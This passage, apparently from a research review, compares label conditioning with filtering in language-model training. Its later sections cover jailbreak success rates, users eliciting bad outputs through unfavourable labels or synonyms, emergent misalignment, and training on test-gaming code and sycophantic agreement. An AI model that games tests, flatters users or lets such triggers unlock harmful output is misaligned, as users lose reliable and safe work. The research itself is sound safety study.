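In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and put the label inside unsafe text instead of before it. They inserted a special token, the harmfulness tag, at a random 5 percent of positions in each unsafe passage. Rates of 3 and 10 percent worked less well. Safe text never contains the tag, so the probability the model assigns to it as the next token indicates how unsafe the text has become.

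A procedure called Safe Beam Search uses this probability when the model writes. It develops several versions of the response at once:

1. The program extends each version with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended version, it calculates the probability that the harmfulness tag would come next.
3. It discards the half with the highest probabilities.
4. It keeps the most likely of the remaining versions and returns to step 1.

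Users of Korbak and colleagues' model request good text with a label, whereas this procedure steers the model away from text that resembles the bad examples. It needs extra computation for every token because the model has to predict one token ahead in each version.

Maini and colleagues also added three kinds of new training text. They rewrote moderately harmful documents to explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and used these dialogues to write moral lessons. They then trained all the models to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on school mathematics, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The share of attacks that still succeeded was:

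| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| Full method, with tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the models less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Korbak and colleagues' first goal was instead to make the model produce less toxic text when nobody asked for any. A filter might achieve that and still leave the model easier to exploit.

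The fall from 20 to about 8 percent suggests that the tags helped. But Maini and colleagues didn't report a model trained on unfiltered web text with tags and none of the new documents, which would have been the direct alternative to filtering. Their comparison of early and late tags changed more than the timing. The model given tags only during fine-tuning had a success rate of about 30 percent, but it was also pretrained without the rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons.

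The models with all the safety measures did about as well on general benchmarks as models trained on ordinary web text. The paper's introduction mentions a modest tendency for the models with these measures to refuse too many harmless requests, but its results section reports none.

### Labels taken from the text itself

A developer who labels text as toxic or safe has to decide which faults matter before pretraining begins. To avoid this, Castillo and colleagues label each short segment of text with a broad vocabulary of 844 groups of related sparse autoencoder features.

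A label helps the model only if the model can't already guess it from the earlier text. Let C be the earlier text, Y the next segment and F its label. The lowest possible average loss is the entropy H(Y | C) without the label and H(Y | C, F) with it. The difference, called the mutual information, measures how much the label improves the prediction. To increase this difference, Castillo and colleagues spliced together pieces of different documents, which made the earlier text less useful for predicting what came next. By the same reasoning, a label of "good" adds little after nine polite sentences, because another polite sentence is likely anyway.

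Castillo and colleagues compared their 3-billion-parameter model with SteerLM-style fine-tuning, which puts the scores in the prompt. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model of similar size, on conversations that began with a list of the same feature groups and their levels. They then asked both models to bring up particular concepts and attacked the models with text designed to suppress those concepts.

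The SteerLM-style model followed the requests less strongly than the model with labels in pretraining and was easier to attack. It kept 73 percent of its original score after one automated attack, compared with 92 percent for the other model. A second attack, trained with reinforcement learning, suppressed 11 of 33 concepts in the SteerLM-style model and 2 of 37 in the model with labels in pretraining. A version of Pythia fine-tuned on requests in plain English followed them more strongly than either model, but the second attack suppressed 21 of its 47 concepts.

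These results agree with Korbak and colleagues' finding that early labels are more robust, but they have more than one possible explanation. The pretrained model receives its labels through a separate encoder that the prompt can't change, while the Pythia models receive labels and attacks in the same stream of text. The two kinds of model also had different pretraining data. Castillo and colleagues removed the difference in data in a smaller experiment by training models of about 400 million parameters on the same data. Their model again resisted attacks much better, but it still combined early labels with a separate encoder.

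Labelling took a lot of computing power, so Castillo and colleagues labelled less text and repeated it almost ten times in training. They think this repetition explains their model's slightly lower scores on most general tests, such as 35.0 percent on the MMLU knowledge test compared with 38.6 for the fine-tuned Pythia. They estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computing power as pretraining. They didn't compare their labels with filtering.

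### Source and quality as metadata

A web address is a much easier label to obtain because it comes with the document. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) extends the control codes of CTRL by putting information about the source before each document. The method uses these labels for the first 90 percent of training and unlabelled text for the last 10 percent, so that the model also works without them.

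*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares full web addresses with scores for educational value and labels for topic and format. Training perplexity fell faster when documents began with their addresses. Some of this fall would happen even if the model learned nothing extra, because an address reveals part of the document's content.

Labels of this kind can also make a model worse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages whose rules the researchers controlled. Models trained with metadata did worse on some tasks when the prompt was short but caught up when it was longer.

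An equation from Castillo and colleagues helps explain this. If f stands for the source of a text, an ordinary model has to predict

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

with the sum running over all possible sources. It therefore learns to guess the source from the text. A model that always receives the source as a label gets less practice at guessing. Without the label, it has to rely on the prompt, and a short prompt contains few clues. The unlabelled text at the end of training, or in Korbak and colleagues' 1 percent of sentences, gives the model some of this practice.

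### A test with larger models

Developers also filter text that is harmless but poorly written or uninformative. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method, which trains a classifier to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web text and keeps the highest-scoring documents. The paper questions whether the scores match what people mean by quality. Labels based on them would have the same weakness.

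Training on weak documents without labelling them may also do little harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested common filters, some keeping half the text and one only 2.1 percent, and found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality data. Labelling therefore needs to outperform both filtering and ordinary training on all the text.

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, made both comparisons with much larger models than Korbak and colleagues had used. A language model graded each document for style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and gave it one of five labels from "low" to "high". In one experiment, they trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch and labelled only the maths and code from one collection, which made up about a fifth of the training text. The model averaged 48.7 on eight tests, compared with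 43.1 after ordinary training on the same text. In other experiments, labelled training reached the same scores as ordinary training with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used for grading.

The benefit depended heavily on the label in the prompt. In this experiment, Cui and colleagues started from a partly trained 7.5-billion-parameter model and continued training one copy on mathematics and another on code. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and the other two columns test programming:

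| Training and label in the prompt | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 |
| Labelled, no label in prompt | 48.2 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| Labelled, "high" | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 |
| Labelled, "medium-high" | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| Labelled, "medium" | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| Labelled, "medium-low" | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
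| Labelled, "low" | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |

The reported gains of 8 to 11 points use whichever label scored best on each test. Cui and colleagues gave the ordinary model the same choice, but the labels had no learned meaning for that model. If a user always asks for "high", as the method would suggest, the gains are 5.5 and 9.6 points in mathematics but less than one point on either programming test.

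Only about 3.5 percent of the code was labelled "high". Cui and colleagues found that this label led the model to import software that the test didn't provide. On MBPP, asking for "low" quality gave a better score than asking for "high", so much of the gain on that test must come from having any label in the prompt, as in training, rather than from asking for good work.

Labels also changed aspects of the code unrelated to whether it worked, such as function names. The original MBPP prompt doesn't separately state the name of the required function. A model trained on a broader mixture and given the label "high" often failed because it chose a more descriptive name, such as "calculate_triangular_prism_volume" instead of "find_Volume". It scored 21.8 percent with this label and 49.6 percent without a label. Cui and colleagues therefore added the function's name and inputs to the prompt, and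 they used this version for the scores in the table.

They also replaced the labels with written critiques, which raised the average on eight tests from 53.1 to 55.7. But they used the test scores to choose the prompt's critique from 50 candidates. The same search raised the average of an ordinary model, which had never trained on critiques, from 46.8 to 49.6. Part of the apparent advantage of critiques may therefore come from trying more prompts.

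Labels still helped late in training, but they reduced a drop in performance rather than preventing it. Cui and colleagues took a 12-billion-parameter model that had trained on 18 trillion tokens and trained it further on a mathematics collection. Its GSM8K score fell from 92.1 to 78.3 with ordinary training and to 87.5 with labels.

To compare labelling with filtering, Cui and colleagues used the same mathematics collection and kept only the documents with the best label, the best two labels or the best three. With the same amount of compute, including more labels gave better scores. The model trained only on the best documents began to get worse after many repetitions of the data, probably because it was memorising a small collection.

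Cui and colleagues conclude that labelling is better than filtering, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of labels from the effect of more text. The documents in the first group all had the same label, which carried no information, so that group amounts to strict filtering. The other groups had both more text and informative labels. No group had the same text without labels, so a looser filter might have done just as well. The comparison also left out documents with the two lowest labels, so it doesn't show whether the worst text is worth keeping.

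## Does fine-tuning on labelled good and bad outputs beat keeping only the good ones?

Labelled training has done better in most published comparisons, but nearly all of them changed something besides the labels. One of its clearest wins was in OpenChat, where a filter would have kept only about 6,000 of 70,000 conversations. Filtered training did slightly better in the offline test of written critiques, where the base model already answered many problems correctly. In theory, the two methods produce the same model given unlimited data and a perfect fit, so the outcome depends on practical limits, which vary between experiments.

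### The direct comparisons

| Method and measure | Model | Evaluator | Filtered | Labelled | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quark, chance of a toxic text in 25 (lower is better) | GPT-2 large | Perspective API | 0.014 or 0.146 | 0.035 | Two versions of the filtered model |
| Chain of Hindsight, summaries preferred | GPT-J | People | 28.2% | 44.0% | Labelled answers came in pairs |
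| Chain of Hindsight, dialogue preferred | GPT-J | People | 19.1% | 39.4% | Labelled answers came in pairs |
| Hindsight instruction relabeling, 12 reasoning tasks | FLAN-T5-large | Answer checker | 56.2% | 67.7% | Possibly more updates with labels |
| Written critiques offline, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness for the filter, GPT-5-nano for the labels | 30.4% | 28.8% | Different evaluators |
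| Written critiques offline, general reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness for the filter, GPT-5-nano for the labels | 44.6% | 43.5% | Different evaluators |
| OpenChat, average win rate | Llama 2 13B | Source of each conversation | 64.5% | 74.0% | Over ten times as many conversations with labels |
| AgentHER, web tasks completed | Qwen2.5-7B | Task success | 17.8% | 14.5% | Labelled data may have left out the successes |

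A clean test would train three models on outputs from the same pool: one on only the good outputs, one on all the outputs without labels, and one on all the outputs with labels. Comparing the second and third models would show the effect of the labels, and comparing the first and third would show whether to keep the bad outputs.

OpenChat comes closest, because its developers trained all three. Adding the GPT-3.5 conversations with labels raised the win rate, but adding them without labels lowered it to 52.7 percent. However, many of the GPT-3.5 conversations were probably good, only weaker than the GPT-4 ones. The result is therefore better evidence for labelling a large second-best source than for training on failures.

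### Two filtered versions of Quark

Lu and colleagues tested filtering by training Quark on only the top fifth of its pool, once with the reward token and once without it. Both versions kept sampling new outputs during training. The last column shows diversity, measured as the number of distinct three-token sequences relative to text length.

| Training data | Reward token | Chance of a toxic text in 25 | Perplexity | Diversity |
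|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five groups | Yes | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.83 |
| Top group only | Yes | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| Top group only | No | 0.146 | 14.19 | 0.77 |

With the token, filtering made toxic text less than half as likely, but the writing became less fluent and much less varied. Lu and colleagues suspect the model overfitted to the texts in the top group. If both models trained for the same number of steps, the filtered model trained on each of those texts five times as often.

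This doesn't show that labels give a better balance between low toxicity and fluency. Lu and colleagues also found that a stronger KL penalty lowers perplexity but slightly increases toxicity. A filtered model with a stronger penalty might have matched the labelled one on both measures, but they report only one penalty setting for the filtered model.

The filtered model trained without the token is ten times as likely to produce toxic text as the one trained with it. The two should have behaved much alike, because a token that begins every training example contains no information about quality and so can't help a model distinguish good text from bad. Lu and colleagues take the poor result without tokens as evidence that tokens are useful, but something else probably differed, perhaps the way the token's new parameters affected training. Whether Quark's labels appear to reduce toxicity therefore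 depends on the filtered model chosen for comparison: Quark is 2.5 times as likely to produce toxic text as the one with the token, but only a quarter as likely as the one without it.

### Labels and pairs in Chain of Hindsight

Excluding ties, raters preferred Chain of Hindsight to fine-tuning on preferred outputs in 61 percent of comparisons for summaries and 67 percent for dialogue. The lead was largest for harmlessness, where Chain of Hindsight won 44.0 percent of comparisons, lost 18.6 percent and tied the rest. For helpfulness, it won 34.7 percent and lost 19.6 percent. Rejected conversations may be especially informative about harm, because they contain many of the examples of what to avoid, and filtering removes them.

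A shortage of good outputs can't be the main reason that fine-tuning on labelled outputs does better than keeping only the good ones. Each comparison supplies one preferred and one rejected answer, so filtering keeps half the data. A preferred answer may still be poor, since it only had to beat one other answer, but the model trained on labelled outputs learns from the same preference judgments.

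To isolate the label, the right comparison is between filtered training and a single label on each answer, without pairs. Raters never judged these two against each other, but Liu and colleagues had them compare each with Chain of Hindsight:

| Lead of Chain of Hindsight over | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred outputs | 15.8 points | 20.3 points |
| A single label per output | 12.7 points | 14.7 points |

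The leads suggest that single labels beat filtering by roughly 3 points on summaries and 6 on dialogue, though preferences between three models may not be additive. Single labels also beat filtering on the automatic tests. Most of the paired model's lead over filtering therefore seems to come from pairing the answers or from the longer training that pairs can involve, and only a small part from the labels.

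### Right and wrong answers

Hindsight instruction relabeling beat filtered training by 11.5 points on average. The two object-tracking tasks on which relabeling also beat ordinary fine-tuning account for 57 percent of this gap. Filtered training scored 15.6 percent on the task with five objects and 10.0 percent on the task with seven. On the other ten tasks, it averaged 64.9 percent, about six points less than relabeling, but it tied relabeling on two and beat it on one.

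Ordinary fine-tuning had the correct answer to every training question, yet it did little better on the two tracking tasks. A lack of correct answers therefore probably doesn't explain the failures there, even though the untrained model got only 15.6 and 6.6 percent right. The wrong answers can't have supplied facts that the right answers lacked, so any benefit they had must have come from how they affected training.

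Zhang and colleagues ran relabeling and filtering with the same code and the same settings for the extra loss terms, which were label smoothing, an entropy term and a contrastive term. The contrastive term, which makes each output less likely under the questions and instructions of other examples, can still affect the two methods differently. If a batch contains a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the term directly discourages the wrong answer after "Generate a correct answer to this problem". This can't happen with filtered data, which contains no wrong answers. Some of relabeling's advantage may therefore come from a penalty on wrong answers and not from the label itself.

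The two methods may also have differed in how many updates they used. Zhang and colleagues list ten training epochs per round for both. If these are passes over the available data, the filtered model would initially have received only about a fifteenth as many updates on the seven-object task.

The comparison with written critiques had the opposite result, though the gap is small. Most of filtered training's 1.6-point lead in mathematics comes from AIME 2024, where it scored 13.3 percent and the labelled model scored 7.5 percent, a difference of fewer than two problems out of 30. Filtered training led by 0 to 1.4 points on the other four tests. The labelled model scored slightly higher on IFEval (38.6 percent to 37.5 percent), which tests instruction following and was unrelated to the training problems.

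Luo and colleagues attribute the deficit to noise, because their model learns from every critique while the filter keeps only correct answers. The filter matched the tests more closely, since it selected for correctness alone and the mathematics tests score only the final answer. The critiques covered clarity, rigour and completeness as well, so prompting with a favourable critique was a less direct way to request a correct answer. The filtered model may also have trained on more correct answers, since the labelled model used one right and one wrong answer from each selected problem, but the paper doesn't give the filtered model's count.

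The labelled model scored 68.7 percent on MATH500, close to the 69.2 percent from filtered training, even though half its training answers were wrong.

### Failed attempts by agents

An agent's failed attempt at a long task can contain dozens of sensible actions, so researchers have more reason to keep it than to keep a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In *Learning from failure* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues proposed fine-tuning agents on failures as well as successes. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) argues that training on negative examples of reasoning improves performance outside the training domain.

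Ding's experiment with web agents gives the clearest figures on labelled failures. Training on successes alone did better than training on the labelled set, but the labelled set may have contained no successes. The experiment therefore shows only that labelled failures are a poor replacement for successes, not whether adding them to successes helps.

In reinforcement learning, filtered behaviour cloning trains an agent to imitate only the best recorded behaviour. Decision Transformer roughly matched it when data were plentiful and usually beat it when they were scarce. Chen and colleagues point out that filtered cloning had an unrealistic advantage, because finding the best cutoff for the recordings requires running each trained agent in the environment. They included the method to understand Decision Transformer, not as a practical alternative.

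A conditioned agent also requires a choice of target return, and *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) describes this choice as one of the method's critical issues. However, a user can try another target return, or another reward token, without retraining the model, whereas each new filtering cutoff requires training another model. This makes labels more convenient even when the best filtered model is equally good.

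*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) compares fine-tuning a language model on only the top responses with fine-tuning on responses grouped by return, where a token labels each group. The paper suggests that labelling has an advantage because the model has to learn the boundary between different returns. It also notes that both methods need some training examples with high returns.

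*RvS* (2021) treats conditioning on a return, filtering out low returns, and weighting as variants of one approach, which turns reinforcement learning into imitation. Across a wide range of recorded datasets, it found that plain supervised learning with a simple feedforward network performed as well as a standard method that learns the value of each action. Weighting has recently become a rival to the other two in language models.

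### Negative weights for wrong answers

A label tells the model when to imitate a bad output. The alternative is to make the bad output less likely after an ordinary prompt, which needs no label when the model is in use. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, did this by giving each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of −0.2. The simplest loss multiplies the reward r by the usual term:

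−r · log p(y | x)

For a correct answer, this is the ordinary loss. For a wrong answer, it becomes 0.2 · log p(y | x), which has no lower limit. Reducing the answer's probability from 1 percent to 0.01 percent lowers the loss by 0.92, and so does each further hundredfold reduction. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by suppressing an answer that the model would almost never write, and damage the model's other abilities in the process.

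RIFT replaces the loss for wrong answers with −r · p(y | x), which is 0.2 · p(y | x) in this case. This value always lies between 0 and 0.2. The first reduction in probability, from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, now lowers the loss by only about 0.002, and further reductions have almost no effect.

For each problem, the base model wrote eight answers. Filtered training used the correct ones and RIFT used all eight. The last two columns give average accuracy on seven mathematics tests:

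| Model | Training problems | Correct answers | Problems with right and wrong answers | Filtered | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 66% | 85% | 25.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 71% | 65% | 45.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 85% | 32% | 42.4% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 35% | 52% | 35.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | NuminaMath | 33% | 58% | 45.4% | 48.8% |
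| Qwen3-1.7B | NuminaMath | 64% | 87% | 39.0% | 42.9% |

RIFT won every time, and within each dataset its lead was larger when more problems had both right and wrong answers. This makes sense because a model can learn more about what makes an answer correct when it trains on a right and a wrong answer to the same problem.

The 11-point lead in the first row is suspicious, though. The filtered model was trained on 15,941 correct answers and barely improved on the untrained model's 22.5 percent. The same model reached 35.9 percent when trained on only 11,235 correct answers to NuminaMath problems. A shortage of good data therefore can't explain the small improvement, but a poor training run might. The paper reports an even larger lead, 19 points, for solving a problem at least once in eight tries. But the filtered model's scores on that measure are identical to Qwen3-1.7B's scores on the other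 measure, which suggests a copying error.

The remaining leads range from 1.8 to 3.9 points. In a related experiment, the standard deviation between repeated RIFT runs was between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the smaller leads could be chance. The filtered models were also trained with different software and a learning rate five times as high. A RIFT run with the reward for wrong answers set to zero would have been filtered training under otherwise identical conditions, but the paper doesn't report one. The strength of the penalty hardly mattered, with rewards of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 giving 37.5, 36.8 and 37.2 percent.

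The formula suggests a possible reason. If an answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is less than one in a billion, and multiplying it by 0.2 leaves practically no penalty. The penalty can have a noticeable effect only if the program applies it to each token separately or averages over tokens, which the formula doesn't show. Until somebody runs the missing comparison, the different learning rates are about as good an explanation for RIFT's smaller leads as the wrong answers.

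### Masking only the wrong steps

Labels and negative weights both apply to a whole output, although most of a failed attempt may be fine. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) judged each step instead. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on recordings of a stronger model trying to fix software problems. For each failed attempt, Claude 4 Sonnet marked every step as good, unnecessary or harmful. The researchers then masked the harmful steps in the loss but left them in the input. The Qwen model could therefore learn how the stronger model recovered from a mistake without learning to make it.

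The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, on which the untrained student solved 7.0 percent:

| Training recordings | Issues solved | Solved in at least one of seven tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| 5,000 failures, harmful steps masked | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Both, no masking | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Both, harmful steps in failures masked | 32.2% | 45.8% |
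| Both, harmful steps in all recordings masked | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Training on the failures alone, with no labels or masks, produced 90 percent of the improvement that training on the successes did. These recordings counted as failures only because the final program didn't pass its tests. They came from a stronger model, so even its unsuccessful work showed the student how to search files, run tests and edit code. A model would probably improve less from training on its own failures.

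When Slinko and colleagues masked the harmful steps in the failures, adding the failures to the successes raised the score by 1.3 points over filtered training, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points. They also found that two models trained with different random seeds differ by 1.1 points on average. They report repeated training only for the models trained on failures alone, so the result for the combined data is less certain than it appears from the interval.

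The masked model also trained on twice as many recordings as the filtered model. The full dataset had about 25,000 recordings, 39 percent of them successes, so Slinko and colleagues could have nearly doubled the filtered set instead. They didn't train a model on that larger set, so it's unclear whether masked failures are as valuable as more successes. Masked failures are useful when no more successes are available, as on hard tasks.

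Claude's marks were unreliable. In 444 steps that the researchers checked by hand, it found only 28 percent of the harmful ones, and 40 percent of the steps it marked as harmful were harmless. Masking about 4 percent of the steps in the successes went with a fall from 32.2 to 29.4 percent. Wrongly masked steps might explain part of this fall, although it seems large for so small a change, and chance could also explain some of it. The experiment didn't include a model trained with a "harmful" label before each bad step, so it doesn't show whether masking individual steps works better than labelling them.

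### What decides the outcome

A shortage of good outputs favours training on labelled good and bad ones, but only if the shortage is severe. In the first RIFT experiment, where 66 percent of answers were correct, sampling 12 answers per problem instead of eight would have given the model trained only on correct answers as many examples as RIFT had. On the seven-object task, where 6.6 percent were correct, replacing the discarded answers would have taken 15 times as many samples. Extra sampling also tends to produce mostly solutions to easy problems, as it did in Chaudhry's experiment.

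How useful the discarded outputs are matters at least as much as how many there are. Labels helped greatly with GPT-3.5's conversations, and even unlabelled failures from a strong coding model were nearly as useful as successes. In these cases, the "bad" outputs were mostly good. A wrong letter in a multiple-choice test has no good parts to learn from, but it can show the model where the boundary between right and wrong lies. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that, during one critical phase of training, each additional negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as each additional positive one, and it singles out near misses. This is evidence that bad outputs can be informative, but it doesn't show that putting a label before the output is the best way to use them.

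Evaluator errors affect both methods, since a bad output wrongly marked "Good" passes the filter in one and is mislabelled in the other. The comparison with written critiques was uneven because the two methods used different evaluators. A fairer version would have filtered the answers by GPT-5-nano's scores, or replaced its critiques with the words "correct" and "wrong". Either change would have shown whether the filter won because it discards bad answers or because it relied on more accurate judgments.

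Filtering can also make outputs too uniform, as happened in Quark when the model trained on its own best texts for many rounds. The evidence from single rounds is weaker. Liu and colleagues' paper on RIFT argues that filtered models find fewer distinct solutions than models trained with DPO. But excluding the row with the apparent copying error, the shares of problems the two kinds of model solve at least once in eight tries differ by at most 1.9 points, and in one case are equal. Slinko and colleagues found no difference between filtering and step masking over seven tries.

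The number of sampling rounds may matter more than the choice between labelling outputs and filtering them. Mathematics scores with written critiques rose about ten points when Luo and colleagues moved from offline to online training. The gap between that online result, 38.7 percent, and the 30.4 percent from one round of filtering therefore includes the effect of new samples as well as any effect of the labels. A fair comparison would use repeated filtering, which the paper doesn't include.

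Chaudhry measured the effect of new samples without any labels. On the problems that the base model sometimes solved, one round of filtered training reached 66.9 percent on the test. Spreading the same number of samples over three rounds raised this to 70.1 percent, and GRPO reached 77.8 percent. Repeated filtering closed about 30 percent of the gap. It drew new samples from the current model only twice, while GRPO did so at each of 300 steps. The rest of the gap could come from GRPO's more frequent sampling or from its use of wrong answers, and the experiment can't separate the two.

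Chaudhry's results also show that filtered training can appear to help even when the model has learned little about the task. One round of filtered training raised accuracy on randomly sampled answers from 42.5 percent to between 51 and 54 percent, but a GRPO model rewarded only for stating a final answer in the right format reached 60.3 percent. When answers were generated by taking the most probable token at every step, none of the single-round filtered models clearly beat the untrained one. A model trained on labelled outputs could make the same superficial gain, so a comparison of the two methods needs to separate better answers from better formatting.

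Anyone comparing the two methods has to choose what to hold equal. If both methods start from the same samples, the labelled model trains on more text and uses more compute. If both train on the same amount of text, the filtered model can repeat its good outputs, which risks overfitting, or sample new ones, which requires more generation and evaluation. Using labels looks best when judgements are hard to obtain and training takes little compute, for example when people have already rated a fixed set of answers. When a program can check new answers with very little effort, a developer can often replace the discarded outputs, so filtering loses much less.

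## Does a model trained on labelled bad outputs produce them unasked?

Feedback conditioning teaches a model to write both good and bad outputs, with only the label to separate them. The model might therefore write bad outputs when the label is missing, when its wording is unfamiliar, or when a hostile user asks for them. Training might instead tie the bad outputs to their label, making them rarer without it. Experiments clearly show that an unfavourable label makes models produce bad outputs, but researchers have tested missing labels much less. The best evidence on missing labels comes from inoculation prompting, a related method that often suppresses bad behaviour under ordinary prompts, though prompts that resemble the training prompts can bring it back.

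### Asking for bad answers

Luo and colleagues tested an unfavourable critique on the same 500 mathematics problems as the three critiques that call an answer correct. It reads "Incoherent and incomplete. Random and unfocused. Unclear and disorganized." The table compares their model with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no training on critiques:

| Critique in the prompt | Feedback-conditional policy | Instruction-tuned model |
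|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 77.5% |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 76.6% |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 77.4% |

The base model solved 63.8 percent before training. Compared with the most favourable critique, the unfavourable one cut accuracy by 51 points and more than doubled the length of the answers, even though it contains no statement that the answer is wrong.

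Luo and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers doesn't limit the model when the critique is favourable. The result supports this, since accuracy rose above the base model's and came within a point of filtered training's. But it also shows that a user can easily get the model to produce the bad behaviour. This hardly matters for bad arithmetic, which nobody gains from requesting, but it would matter if the label produced insults or insecure code.

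Luo and colleagues report no score for the trained model when it is given no critique. They mention using an empty critique as a neutral label, but only as an idea for future work.

### Leaving the label out

If a random few of the training examples have no label, the best prediction for them is, in theory, the mixture of all outputs in the training data. For the three summaries of the landlord post, this is the reference model's own mixture, of which the panel approves 38 percent. A user who forgot the label would therefore lose the improvement but get outputs no worse than the reference model's.

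This holds only if the training data reflect what the reference model normally writes. Luo and colleagues kept one right and one wrong answer to each selected problem, so half of their training answers are correct, even for problems the base model solved seven times out of eight. If every training example has a label, as in their experiment, the loss also doesn't determine what the model does without a label.

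Cui and colleagues ran some of the few experiments that tested this case, using labelled pretraining. Without a label in the prompt, their model did worse than an ordinary one on two of the four tests. Leaving out the label can therefore more than cancel the improvement from training, at least on some tasks.

### Deleting the unfavourable label

Lu and colleagues found that at every stage of Quark training, text was most toxic when generated after the lowest reward token and least toxic after the highest. Toxicity fell during training for every token, including the lowest, as better outputs entered the data pool.

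Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the low-reward tokens before releasing a model to the public, so that nobody can put them in a prompt. A language model stores an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary and looks it up when the token appears in the input. Quark's reward tokens are new and have no other use, so a developer can erase their embeddings without affecting ordinary text.

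Lu and colleagues expect deleting the token to make toxic text rarer but acknowledge that it isn't a complete solution. The rest of the network keeps whatever it learned from the toxic examples. Someone with a copy of the model could try to bring the toxic text back by fine-tuning the model or searching for another input with the same effect as the deleted token.

A developer can't delete labels made of ordinary words, because a model needs "bad" to write about a bad harvest and "toxic" to write about chemicals. A program could block the exact phrase used in training, but users could rephrase it. Words seem easier to learn as labels because they already have meanings, but those meanings may also let synonyms trigger the learned behaviour.

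Even a new token can become linked to ordinary words. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers trained models on unsafe behaviour using system prompts (instructions given before a conversation) that contained a "quarantine" token. They then asked the models for synonyms of the token and replaced it in the prompt with the most frequent answers. The synonyms often still triggered misaligned behaviour, as did prompts that negated the original instruction. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs, but it suggests that other prompts may still trigger the behaviour after a token is deleted.

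### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, a developer takes training examples that show an unwanted trait and adds an instruction to show that trait. The developer trains the model on them with the ordinary loss, then leaves out the instruction when the model is used. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with Spanish answers in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish without that instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. Adding the instruction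 to the Spanish half made the model reliably answer in French.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If it raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss for that word falls from 4.6 to 0.1, which leaves much less loss for training to reduce by changing the model's general habits. Instructions that didn't describe the trait had little effect. When the training data contained insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors failed.

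The insecure code experiment studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this spread, but the models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, possibly because it described general malice rather than insecure code.

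In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn a skill from flawed examples without picking up the flaw. In one experiment, every training solution to a programming problem just returned the value that the visible test expected. They added instructions asking for code that passes only this test. With two of the four instructions, the trained Qwen 2 model solved more problems correctly than before training, even though it had trained on no real solutions. It probably learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

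They also found a way to predict which instructions will work. The correlations below compare how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training with how well it suppressed the behaviour when used in training:

| Task | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Code that passes only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | Agreeing with a user's wrong solution | 0.57 |
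| Rating restaurant reviews | Higher ratings for reviews that mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Replying to Reddit posts | Harassment | 0.69 |

The programming figure is for Mixtral because none of the instructions brought out the behaviour in the untrained Qwen 2 model, which couldn't yet follow instructions well. Small changes in wording could also matter a great deal. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

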